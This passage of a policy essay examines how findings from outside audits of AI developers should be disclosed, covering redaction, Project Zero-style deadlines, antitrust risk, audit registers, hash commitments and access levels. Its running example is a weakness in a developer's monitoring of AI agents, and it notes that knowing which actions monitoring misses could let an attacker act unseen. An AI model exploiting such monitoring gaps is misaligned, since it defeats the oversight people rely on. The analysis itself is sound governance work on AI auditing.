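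The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, makes similar distinctions. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biology evaluation into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, the broad method, the study's limitations and the main findings, such as the overall level of risk. Governments, other developers and trusted researchers may also see detailed methods and full accounts of how someone could cause harm. Details of specific weaknesses in a model go only to those who need them, such as the developer and national security agencies. These are general recommendations, and the Forum allows exceptions depending on the results, but the main findings are public by default.

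### A delay that ends

Computer security researchers have long dealt with flaws that are dangerous both to publish and to keep secret. They usually use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor first and withholds the details while the vendor prepares a repair. The difficult part is deciding who sets the publication date. Researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, had let vendors set it for over a decade. Many repairs took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

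Project Zero now gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw. If the vendor releases a repair in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, though a vendor that commits to releasing a repair within the next 14 days can get an extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, and vendors can ask for three more (Willis, 2021).

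Suppose the audit team tells A about the weakness in its monitoring on 1 March. If A repairs it on 10 April, the joint body publishes the description 30 days later, on 10 May. If A does nothing, the body publishes it on 30 May, and A cannot delay that date by arguing about the repair.

Deadlines of this kind rarely lead to the publication of an unrepaired flaw. Of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The other 60 were not repaired in that time. Google has made exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases. It lists the longest, for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, at 216 days.

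The comparison between software flaws and weaknesses in AI systems has limits. Project Zero argues that publishing an unrepaired flaw barely helps attackers, because an attack usually needs several parts and they would still have to build the others. But somebody who knows which actions A's monitoring ignores might need nothing else. Some weaknesses in AI models may also take longer than 90 days to repair, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests releasing details after the repair or after a preset time, "e.g., 12 months". That is a long time for a model that A may replace sooner, but it is still much better than no date. A deadline makes no sense for a method of causing biological harm, because repairing A's model would not make the method safe to publish.

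These objections apply to the description of the weakness. They give much less reason to delay the conclusion, which B needs most while A's monitoring is still broken.

### What rivals may learn about one another

A deadline determines when the public sees the details, but B, C and D might expect to see them earlier as members of the body. They are also A's competitors, and competition law limits what competitors may tell one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). According to ProMarket, the US Department of Justice has made clear that exchanging information can be a violation even if no explicit price-fixing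 follows.

An audit report could easily cause this kind of harm by accident. Suppose B learns from the full report on A that A will not release its next agent until June. B had been hurrying to release its own in March, but now it can wait until June too. Customers wait three months longer, even though A and B made no agreement and the report was about safety.

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that sharing model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques can be similar. Discussing capabilities, release dates and training spending carries more antitrust risk.

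*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, proposes three tests: whether information is strategic or routine, recent or historical, and about one company or an aggregate of several. The finding about A does badly on the last two because it is recent and names A. B needs both features, since it cannot use last year's industry average to decide whether to admit A's agents. The body's best argument would be that a miss rate is not strategic, because it reveals nothing about A's prices, output or plans. Publishing the finding should also help, because information that A's customers also have is less useful for quiet coordination than information that only A's rivals have.

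European law can also put the recipient at risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that receives a competitor's sensitive information is generally taken to have accepted it unless it publicly distances itself or reports the matter to the authorities, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*. If the body emailed B the full report on A, B could face a legal problem even if it hadn't asked for the report. A legal duty to cooperate does not remove the risk. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that companies should exchange only what the regulation in question requires.

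In September 2026, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The suit is not about audits, but such plaintiffs would be very interested in a private report showing each company how fast the others were moving.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. It also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed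 an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

A joint body could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells applicants in advance whether the department intends to challenge their plan. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Such a letter would be worth having, but the department might later withdraw it, and it would not stop a private lawsuit.

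### How an independent redactor helps

Companies already have ways to handle information that their competitors must not see. According to the law firm Steptoe, companies in regulatory collaborations often appoint a trustee, who collects data from each of them under confidentiality agreements, checks it and combines it. Each company then sees its own data and the combined result.

An independent redactor who works for none of the members could do a similar job for audit reports. The team would send her the full draft, and A would send her the passages it wants removed, with a reason for each. She would decide whether each reason is genuine, whether a vaguer phrase would protect the secret just as well, and whether the remaining text still supports the conclusion. In the example, she would delete the June release date and keep the twenty-eight misses. B, C and D would receive only her version.

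The redactor also decides which statements are sensitive facts and which are findings, a decision A should not make alone. She will still need A's engineers to point out details that look harmless but reveal a secret in combination. But A has to persuade her to withhold those details, and it cannot get them withheld by not replying.

Combining data is a poor substitute for redaction when there are few companies. If the body published an average miss rate of 45 per cent for A and B, and B knew its own rate was 20 per cent, B could work out that A's was 70. American Action Forum, a think tank, cites an allegation that the data company Agri Stats anonymised its reports so loosely that firms could recognise their competitors. The think tank suggests requiring a minimum number of firms, or capping any one firm's share of the data, before a figure is published, though four developers might well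 be too few.

Project Zero shows that one company can also keep a rival's secrets from most of its own staff. Its researchers work for Google and find flaws in other companies' products, but typically only the team and a few engineers working within it can read the reports before publication. This requires other companies to trust Google's internal rules. A redactor whom no member employs would require less trust.

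### What the international network advises

The most direct advice on what evaluators should share comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's member of the network, recommends maximising transparency by default. At a minimum, evaluators should explain the test's purpose, how they measured the result, which version and settings of the system they tested, how uncertain the result is, and any ties they have to the developer.

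The audit of A could meet all of these demands without publishing any logs. ISED wants almost all evaluations to give a range, such as 55 to 82 per cent for A's miss rate, as well as a single figure, because readers care how the system would do on similar cases, not only those in the test.

ISED recommends that evaluators think carefully before publishing test data with dangerous content, lessons from attacks on the system, or questions that could end up in the training data of later models. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, evaluators can describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples. ISED also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail to fix a weakness. When evaluators decide what to release about an attack, they should consider what somebody could infer from the released material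 as well as what it states.

After the network met in San Diego in 2025, its members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what to share among the open questions. That post comes from one member and is not an agreed text. Earlier, Thurnherr (2025) proposed in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories with the network, withhold others, and judge the rest case by case.

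ISED gives sensible advice to an evaluator who is free to choose what to withhold. It does not settle whose decision stands if A and the evaluator disagree, or when the withholding ends, and A will probably want to argue about both.

### When the secret is the evidence

The strongest evidence of a danger is sometimes too dangerous to publish. If a model produces a working plan for a new biological weapon, the plan itself would best convince a sceptical expert, but nobody should publish it. Commercial secrets create the same difficulty, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's pace.

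The Frontier Model Forum accepts that even a main finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness. In some cases, the Forum would also leave out the name of the tested model. This is reasonable for a single report, but across many reports, attackers can learn from which ones omit the name. Suppose five biology reports in a hundred find something dangerous, and evaluators omit the model's name only in those five. An attacker who sees a report without a name can then infer that a dangerous model exists, and may have only a few candidates to try.

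Evaluators can avoid this by leaving out the same details every time. If no biology report ever names the virus in a test question, an attacker learns nothing from its absence, and most readers will not miss it. Leaving the model's name out of all hundred reports would do much more harm, because it would make ninety-five of them nearly useless for no good reason. It is therefore better to decide the form of the public report before the test and include only what the body is willing to publish whatever the result.

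The Forum also reports that some experts argue claims of safety should come with more openness than claims of danger. A team that finds no dangerous ability has less to withhold, so it can show its work. The argument is sound, but following it would leave warnings with less public evidence than reassurances. A could exploit this by complaining that the team has made a grave accusation without showing any evidence.

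Review by other experts can partly make up for the missing evidence if they have permission to read it. Approval from even one reviewer who catches half of the team's wrong conclusions, and never objects to a right one, would raise readers' confidence from 80 to about 89 per cent. The public still would not see the evidence, but it would not have to rely on one team's judgement alone. The team can sometimes also repeat the test on a harmless task that needs similar skills and publish that result in full, though A will reply, perhaps correctly, that the two tasks differ.

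If even the conclusion would help an attacker too much, the body can publish what readers should do without saying why. "Members should not run A's agents on their systems before 1 June" gives B what it needs. Readers will also learn that something is wrong, so this keeps the finding only partly secret. The body should include a date by which it will publish the reason or explain why it still cannot.

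### What readers can infer from silence

All of this assumes that some public version appears. If nothing appears, readers may still learn something, depending on what they knew beforehand.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that people take silence as a sign of bad results. Suppose readers know that A has a report with its true miss rate, and that A can publish or withhold the report but cannot alter it. Before the audit, readers thought every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. If developers stayed silent whenever their rate was above 50 per cent, readers would expect silent developers to miss 75 per cent on average. A developer with a rate of 60 per cent would then do better to publish. Once every developer below 75 per cent publishes, readers expect the silent ones to average about 88 per cent, so a developer with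 a rate of 80 per cent publishes too. This continues until only the very worst developers are silent, and readers assume the worst about any developer that doesn't publish.

This argument fails when readers do not know whether a report exists. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that readers then cannot tell someone withholding bad news from someone who has no news. If the argument always held, A's veto would be useless and the joint body would hardly need rules on release.

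In the same example, suppose that readers think a share p of developers have been audited, that audits are unrelated to how good a developer's monitoring is, and that each developer wants readers to assume the lowest possible miss rate. Developers then publish only rates below (1 − √(1 − p))/p. If p is one half, this threshold is about 59 per cent, so A, with a miss rate of 70 per cent, stays silent, and readers assume that it misses about 59 per cent. If p is 0.9, the threshold is about 76 per cent, so A publishes. A's monitoring and honesty are the same in both cases, but readers are more confident in the second that an audit report exists.

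Trade secrets weaken the argument in another way. Suppose everyone knows that the report exists, but publishing it would reveal secrets that A values as much as 20 points on its miss rate. Developers then publish only rates below 60 per cent, and A stays silent again. If A may redact those secrets, it can no longer use them to excuse its silence. Fair redaction rules can therefore make publication safer and also give readers more reason to suspect a developer that stays silent.

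Real readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports laboratory experiments in which people were not sceptical enough about information that others chose to withhold. A busy customer may never think about a report she did not see.

Reports are also delayed or lost for innocent reasons, which further weakens the inference that a missing report found a serious problem. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 audits find a serious problem and developers block half of those 200 reports. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the other 900 reports fail to appear because of illness, slow lawyers or a lost contract. That removes another 270 reports, 30 of which contain a serious problem. In total, 130 of the 370 missing reports contain a serious problem, so the probability that any one of them does is only 35 per cent. A developer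 that blocked its report can therefore plausibly attribute its absence to legal delays.

Now suppose that a firm deadline cuts innocent failures to 2 per cent. Only 18 reports are then missing for innocent reasons, and two of those contain a serious problem. In total, 102 of the 118 missing reports contain a serious problem, so a missing report has an 86 per cent chance of containing one.

Deadlines achieve this only if readers know which audits took place. Suppose the 1,000 audited developers belong to a group of 10,000, a fifth of the others also have serious problems, and nobody outside knows who had an audit. A developer with no published report then has about a 21 per cent chance of having a serious problem, with or without the deadline, which is hardly more than the 20 per cent readers would have assumed anyway.

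### Registers, notices and hashes

The most useful safeguard is therefore a public register of audits begun. The body would add an entry when the team and A agree on access, before anyone knows the result. The entry would name the team and A, describe the subject in a sentence, and give the report's due date. If A withdrew or narrowed the scope, the entry would stay, with a note of the change. Leading medical journal editors adopted a similar remedy in 2005, when they began requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, because trials with unfavourable results often went unpublished.

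Computer security has a similar practice of announcing a finding while withholding its details. Under a trial policy that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the date of its report and the 90-day deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Willis concedes that this may bring some vendors unwelcome attention but expects it to help attackers little, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws.

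If the body audited developers only when it suspected them, each entry in an AI register would look like an accusation, which would make the register more sensitive. Routine audits of every member would mostly solve this. The subject line also needs careful wording, because "failures of monitoring on long tasks" would reveal part of the finding, while an attacker would learn very little from "monitoring of agents".

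The register should record what happened on the due date. Project Zero labels a flaw "Deadline-Exceeded" if the vendor missed the deadline and "Deadline-Grace" if it used the extension. In the example with the firm deadline, 16 of the 118 missing reports contained no serious problem, and those developers would suffer for somebody else's delay. The team should therefore state why a report is late and when it will appear. This explanation should not come from A, because a developer that has blocked a report can always give an innocent reason.

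A redaction notice serves the same purpose within a published report. For A, it might read: "The redactor removed two paragraphs at A's request because they describe an unrepaired weakness. The conclusion depends on them. The body will publish them by 30 May." The notice should also cover facts that the team chose to remove itself, since readers lack those too. The size of a redaction can also reveal information. If a black bar is wide enough for only one digit, readers know that A missed fewer than ten cases, so a mark of standard width is safer.

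Unlike these safeguards, a cryptographic commitment would reveal whether somebody had changed the report between the day the team finished it and the day it came out. It relies on a hash, a short string computed from a file, which is 64 characters long under the common SHA-256 method. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The body would publish the report's hash in the register on the day the team signs the report. When the report comes out, anyone can compute the hash again and see whether the two match.

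Security researchers have for years informally announced flaws while withholding the details. A commenter on a forum thread about Project Zero's new policy, *Policy and Disclosure*, describes the classic version, in which a researcher announces a serious flaw in a product and posts only the hash of a file that proves it.

A report with two paragraphs redacted will not match the hash of the complete report. The body can instead hash each paragraph separately and publish the full list of hashes. Readers can then confirm each paragraph they receive, including the two redacted ones when the body releases them in May.

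Hashing alone may not conceal a short paragraph, because an attacker can guess the text. If the hidden text is "A's monitoring missed 28 of 40 cases", an attacker who guesses the wording can compute the hash for every number from 0 to 40 and see which one matches. The team prevents this by adding a long random string to each paragraph before hashing it, and releasing the string only with the paragraph.

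A hash shows that a report's text has not changed since a certain day, but not that the report is true. It cannot show whether A persuaded the team to soften the wording the week before, unless the team also published a hash of its first draft before A saw it. Nor can it show that the redactor had good reasons for what she removed. A dishonest team could write a favourable report and an unfavourable one, publish both hashes, and later reveal whichever suited it, so the register should accept only one final hash for each audit.

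Nobody can recover a report from its hash, either. If A deletes the only copy, the 64 characters in the register will prove only that some file once existed, so the redactor should keep a copy.

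## Whether developers and states would still grant access

A register and a firm deadline help only if the developer lets an audit team in. A developer that can't block publication may refuse entry or show the team less. Supporters of a veto can fairly say that their critics compare a blocked report with a complete one, when without a veto there may be no report.

What the public learns depends on how much the team sees and how much of that it may publish. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate. Suppose A is free to refuse audits. It shows the team 30 per cent of the relevant facts if the team may publish everything, 70 per cent if A may redact on narrow grounds, and 90 per cent if A has a veto. Narrow redactions remove a fifth of what the team could report, and A uses a veto to remove four-fifths. Suppose instead that B, C and D won't run A's agents without an audit. A then shows the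 team nearly the same amount under every rule.

| Rule | Share of what it sees that the team may publish | Team sees, if A is free to refuse | Public learns | Team sees, if A needs the audit | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team publishes everything | 100% | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| A may redact on narrow grounds | 80% | 70% | 56% | 85% | 68% |
| A may veto anything | 20% | 90% | 18% | 90% | 18% |

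A limited right to redact works better than either extreme in the first case. In the second, it only reduces what the public learns, because A would have shown almost as much without it. If redactions remove a fifth of the material, the right is worth granting only when it leads A to show over a quarter more than it would without the right.

The calculation treats all facts as equally important, which makes redaction look better than it is. If A may choose which fifth to remove, it will start with the twenty-eight misses, and the public could learn 56 per cent of the facts without learning the most important one.

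Access can also do good even if the public learns nothing. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic repaired one fault less than 24 hours after METR found it. If a dispute over publication had kept METR out, the fault might have lasted much longer. The objection is therefore strongest where quick repair matters more than public knowledge. METR did publish a report on the exercise, though, so Anthropic did not have to choose between quick repair and public knowledge.

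### Two states that kept inspectors out

China's example shows that a state that has refused inspectors for years may admit them once refusing has serious consequences. The American accounting board must also inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China would not allow full inspections of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing its sovereignty and the risk that auditors' working papers contained state secrets. Chinese companies still raised money in New York for more than a decade.

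In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in the United States, disclosed that staff had invented about $310 million in sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American markets to stop trading a company's shares if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row.

China signed an agreement in August 2022 that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, read complete working papers and interview staff. More than thirty of the board's employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. In May 2023 it published reports of serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits its inspectors had examined, and China let them return that year.

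This is good evidence against the claim that a party without a veto will always refuse access. But China accepted a fairly mild form of publication, since the board's reports don't name the audited clients. And two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange, which may have spared Beijing from opening its most sensitive files. A penalty for refusing inspection can drive out the parties that inspectors most want to examine.

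Iran, by contrast, restricted the IAEA's access after being criticised. In June 2022 the agency's Board of Governors criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. In September 2023, after dozens of governments had criticised it at a board meeting, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attack. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, and in July Iran suspended cooperation.

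An interim deal between the United States and Iran in June 2026 seemed to reopen the sites. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) called inspections a key part of the deal, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Tehran insisted the main sites would stay closed until a final deal. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by mid-November inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant but no other facility. The agency had last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at about 440 kilograms. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could not tell where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq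 Al-Awsat.

Iran's stated reasons mostly concern security. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not advance while the United States publicly threatened further attacks. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, as saying that the agency probably wanted to inspect the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. A report on bomb damage would help whoever planned the next raid, though Iran may be using this as an excuse. A developer might similarly object that a report on its monitoring would help attackers.

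The cuts in access in 2022 and 2023 support the objection, since both followed public criticism. The much larger cut followed a bombing campaign, which no publication rule would have prevented. A veto might have kept some cameras in place, but other states would then have had little reason to believe the reports.

The IAEA also kept the power to report that it had been unable to carry out its checks. In its November report, it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It sent the report to member states in confidence, but news agencies had the contents the same day. Other states can therefore learn that a state refused access even when they can't learn the facts it withheld. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid outcome of an AI audit, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information.

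### What AI developers show now

Developers carry out most AI evaluations without outsiders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal.

Outsiders who do get in often see little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

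- At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works.
- At the middle level, they also get substantial information, can see some of the model's internal calculations and can train it further on their own data.
- At the highest, they can examine and alter everything inside the model, and the developer gives them comprehensive information about it.

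Evaluators often get only the lowest level of access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. They also get little time. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least twenty business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For A's monitoring, the lowest level of access would give the team a list of safeguards. The middle level would add A's own figures on how well they perform, and the highest would let the team test the monitoring software directly. A team with only the list might never find the twenty-eight misses, even if it could publish everything it wrote. Any promise of free publication should therefore come with a stated level of access.

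It is harder to establish whether developers show less when they can't block a report. None of the four developers in METR's May report could veto it, yet all of them gave access to their internal models, and Anthropic later gave METR access again without a veto. OpenAI let evaluators study its monitoring from inside, but only on the condition that the public summary stay broad. Developers thus seem willing to grant access without a veto, but they may still require control over the published details in return for deeper access. All these companies volunteered, so the examples provide no evidence about companies that refused.

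Developers also fear that courts could force disclosure. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that a federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A veto over publication would not protect A from such an order. Agreed procedures would help more, such as requiring the team to warn A of any legal demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment.

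Deep access can also be safer than remote testing if evaluators work on A's premises, on A's computers and under escort. With strict enough rules on their next jobs, evaluators might even take fewer secrets to rivals than A's own engineers, who may be free to join one. If better security can persuade A to open its systems, the public need not give A a veto over the release of findings in exchange for access.

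Charnock, Williams and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which A could block the findings but the public would still learn the audit's purpose and dates. Suppose that five of ten developers have weak monitoring. Without the clause, only four join, and the public reads four full reports. With it, all ten join and the five with bad results withdraw. If developers withdraw only after bad results, readers can infer which of the ten had them, but not what is wrong with those five. If even one developer withdrew over an unrelated legal dispute, that inference would be unreliable. The paper itself recommends a narrow right to redact, with a guarantee that developers can't block findings.

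### How much a published finding costs

Published findings have not forced developers to do much, which makes the fear of publication harder to credit. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.

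Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

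Companies may have acted on some of that 86 per cent of serious findings without announcing the repairs or crediting the evaluator, and secrecy is especially likely when the repair concerns a safeguard. The result still weakens the objection, because a developer that rarely has to answer published findings publicly has less reason to keep auditors out. It also weakens the case for publication, which does little good if nobody has to respond. A rule requiring A to answer each serious finding within thirty days would make publication more useful, but it would probably also make A more reluctant to admit the team voluntarily.

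### Softer reports without a veto

A developer that can decide whom to invite next year may not need a veto to influence what auditors report. Suppose an audit team earns $2 million a year from developer A and thinks A will renew the contract with probability 0.9 after a mild report and 0.6 after a harsh one. Harsh wording then costs the team $600,000 in expected income, even though nobody at A has asked for a milder report.

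Credit ratings failed in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies were free to publish what they liked, but they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, while the nonprofits with which it was discussing pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no fee for its assessments and relies on donations. Forgoing fees removes the $600,000 problem, but evaluators still need the developer's invitation. METR and Redwood's worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders shows that this need alone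 can affect a report. Donations also create ties, since *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurring among the funders of the evaluators it mapped.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At the spending levels the paper cites, a contribution of 0.05 per cent of capital spending on general-purpose AI would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors who work with a single company.

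Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, and their example of Meta's Oversight Board supports this. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, which hears appeals over content on Meta's platforms, but the board still depends on the company for more money. Under their plan, a separately governed administrator would collect fees from companies and assign the evaluators. A could object to a team over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests, which neither A nor the original team could block.

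*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) goes further and proposes publicly funded institutes that the law shields from the companies they evaluate. Public money would replace A's fee, but it may also replace A's influence with that of a government that wants A to win. A pooled fund with fixed contributions from all seven members seems safer for a joint body, as long as no member can withhold its share after a bad report.

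None of these plans fully solves the problem as long as A can turn teams away. If the fund sends a team that wrote a harsh report last year and A refuses to admit it, other teams will notice. Pooled funding therefore needs to come with guaranteed access.

### When refusal has a price

When the law requires inspection, the inspected party can't offer access in exchange for control of the inspectors' reports. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. If a law guaranteed access to A in the same way, a right to redact would have to be justified by the harm that disclosure would do.

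A legal duty would also be fairer to developers that already cooperate. Developer A risks embarrassment by inviting a team, while C can refuse every auditor and appear to have no problems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that this could discourage voluntary audits. Statutes that already require audits, such as Illinois's, remove part of that disadvantage.

The law can require access without making people cooperate. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time, and later audits suffered. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving an arbitrator the power to make final decisions in disputes over access. That would help against open refusal, but less against an engineer who answers only the exact question asked.

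Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers instead offer much lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, though they concede that the global nature of AI risks makes this difficult and that strong liability laws would have to come first. Insurers also have little need for the report to be public. Suppose that A pays $50 million a year in premiums and an audit would earn it a 20 per cent discount. The $10 million saving might well outweigh the trouble of hosting a team. But if there is an even chance of a bad report that would cost A $300 million in sales, A expects to lose $150 million by publishing, which the saving would not cover. Insurers might therefore secure access for the team without getting the findings published.

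Published findings are more useful to investors, because people buying A's shares want to know about anything that could make the price fall. But investors care about A's losses, so a weakness that would mostly harm B's systems might interest them only if B could sue A.

States can't rely on a higher authority to compel one another, so a treaty needs penalties that work without the offender's consent. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", but any permanent member of the Council can veto new sanctions. The American delisting law didn't need the Council's agreement. It set a date and threatened something China valued, and China could avoid the penalty by complying. Iran had already suffered sanctions and bombing, and may have doubted that opening its sites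 would end either.

A joint AI body could copy the delisting law by requiring members to stop running A's agents thirty days after A refuses an audit, unless they vote to make an exception. Suppose this would cost A $500 million, and A expects to lose $150 million from publication. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that members will carry out the threat, the expected cost of refusing is $125 million, so A keeps the team out. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $250 million, so A lets the team in. But B may depend on A's agents by then, and would be voting on a penalty that also hurts B.
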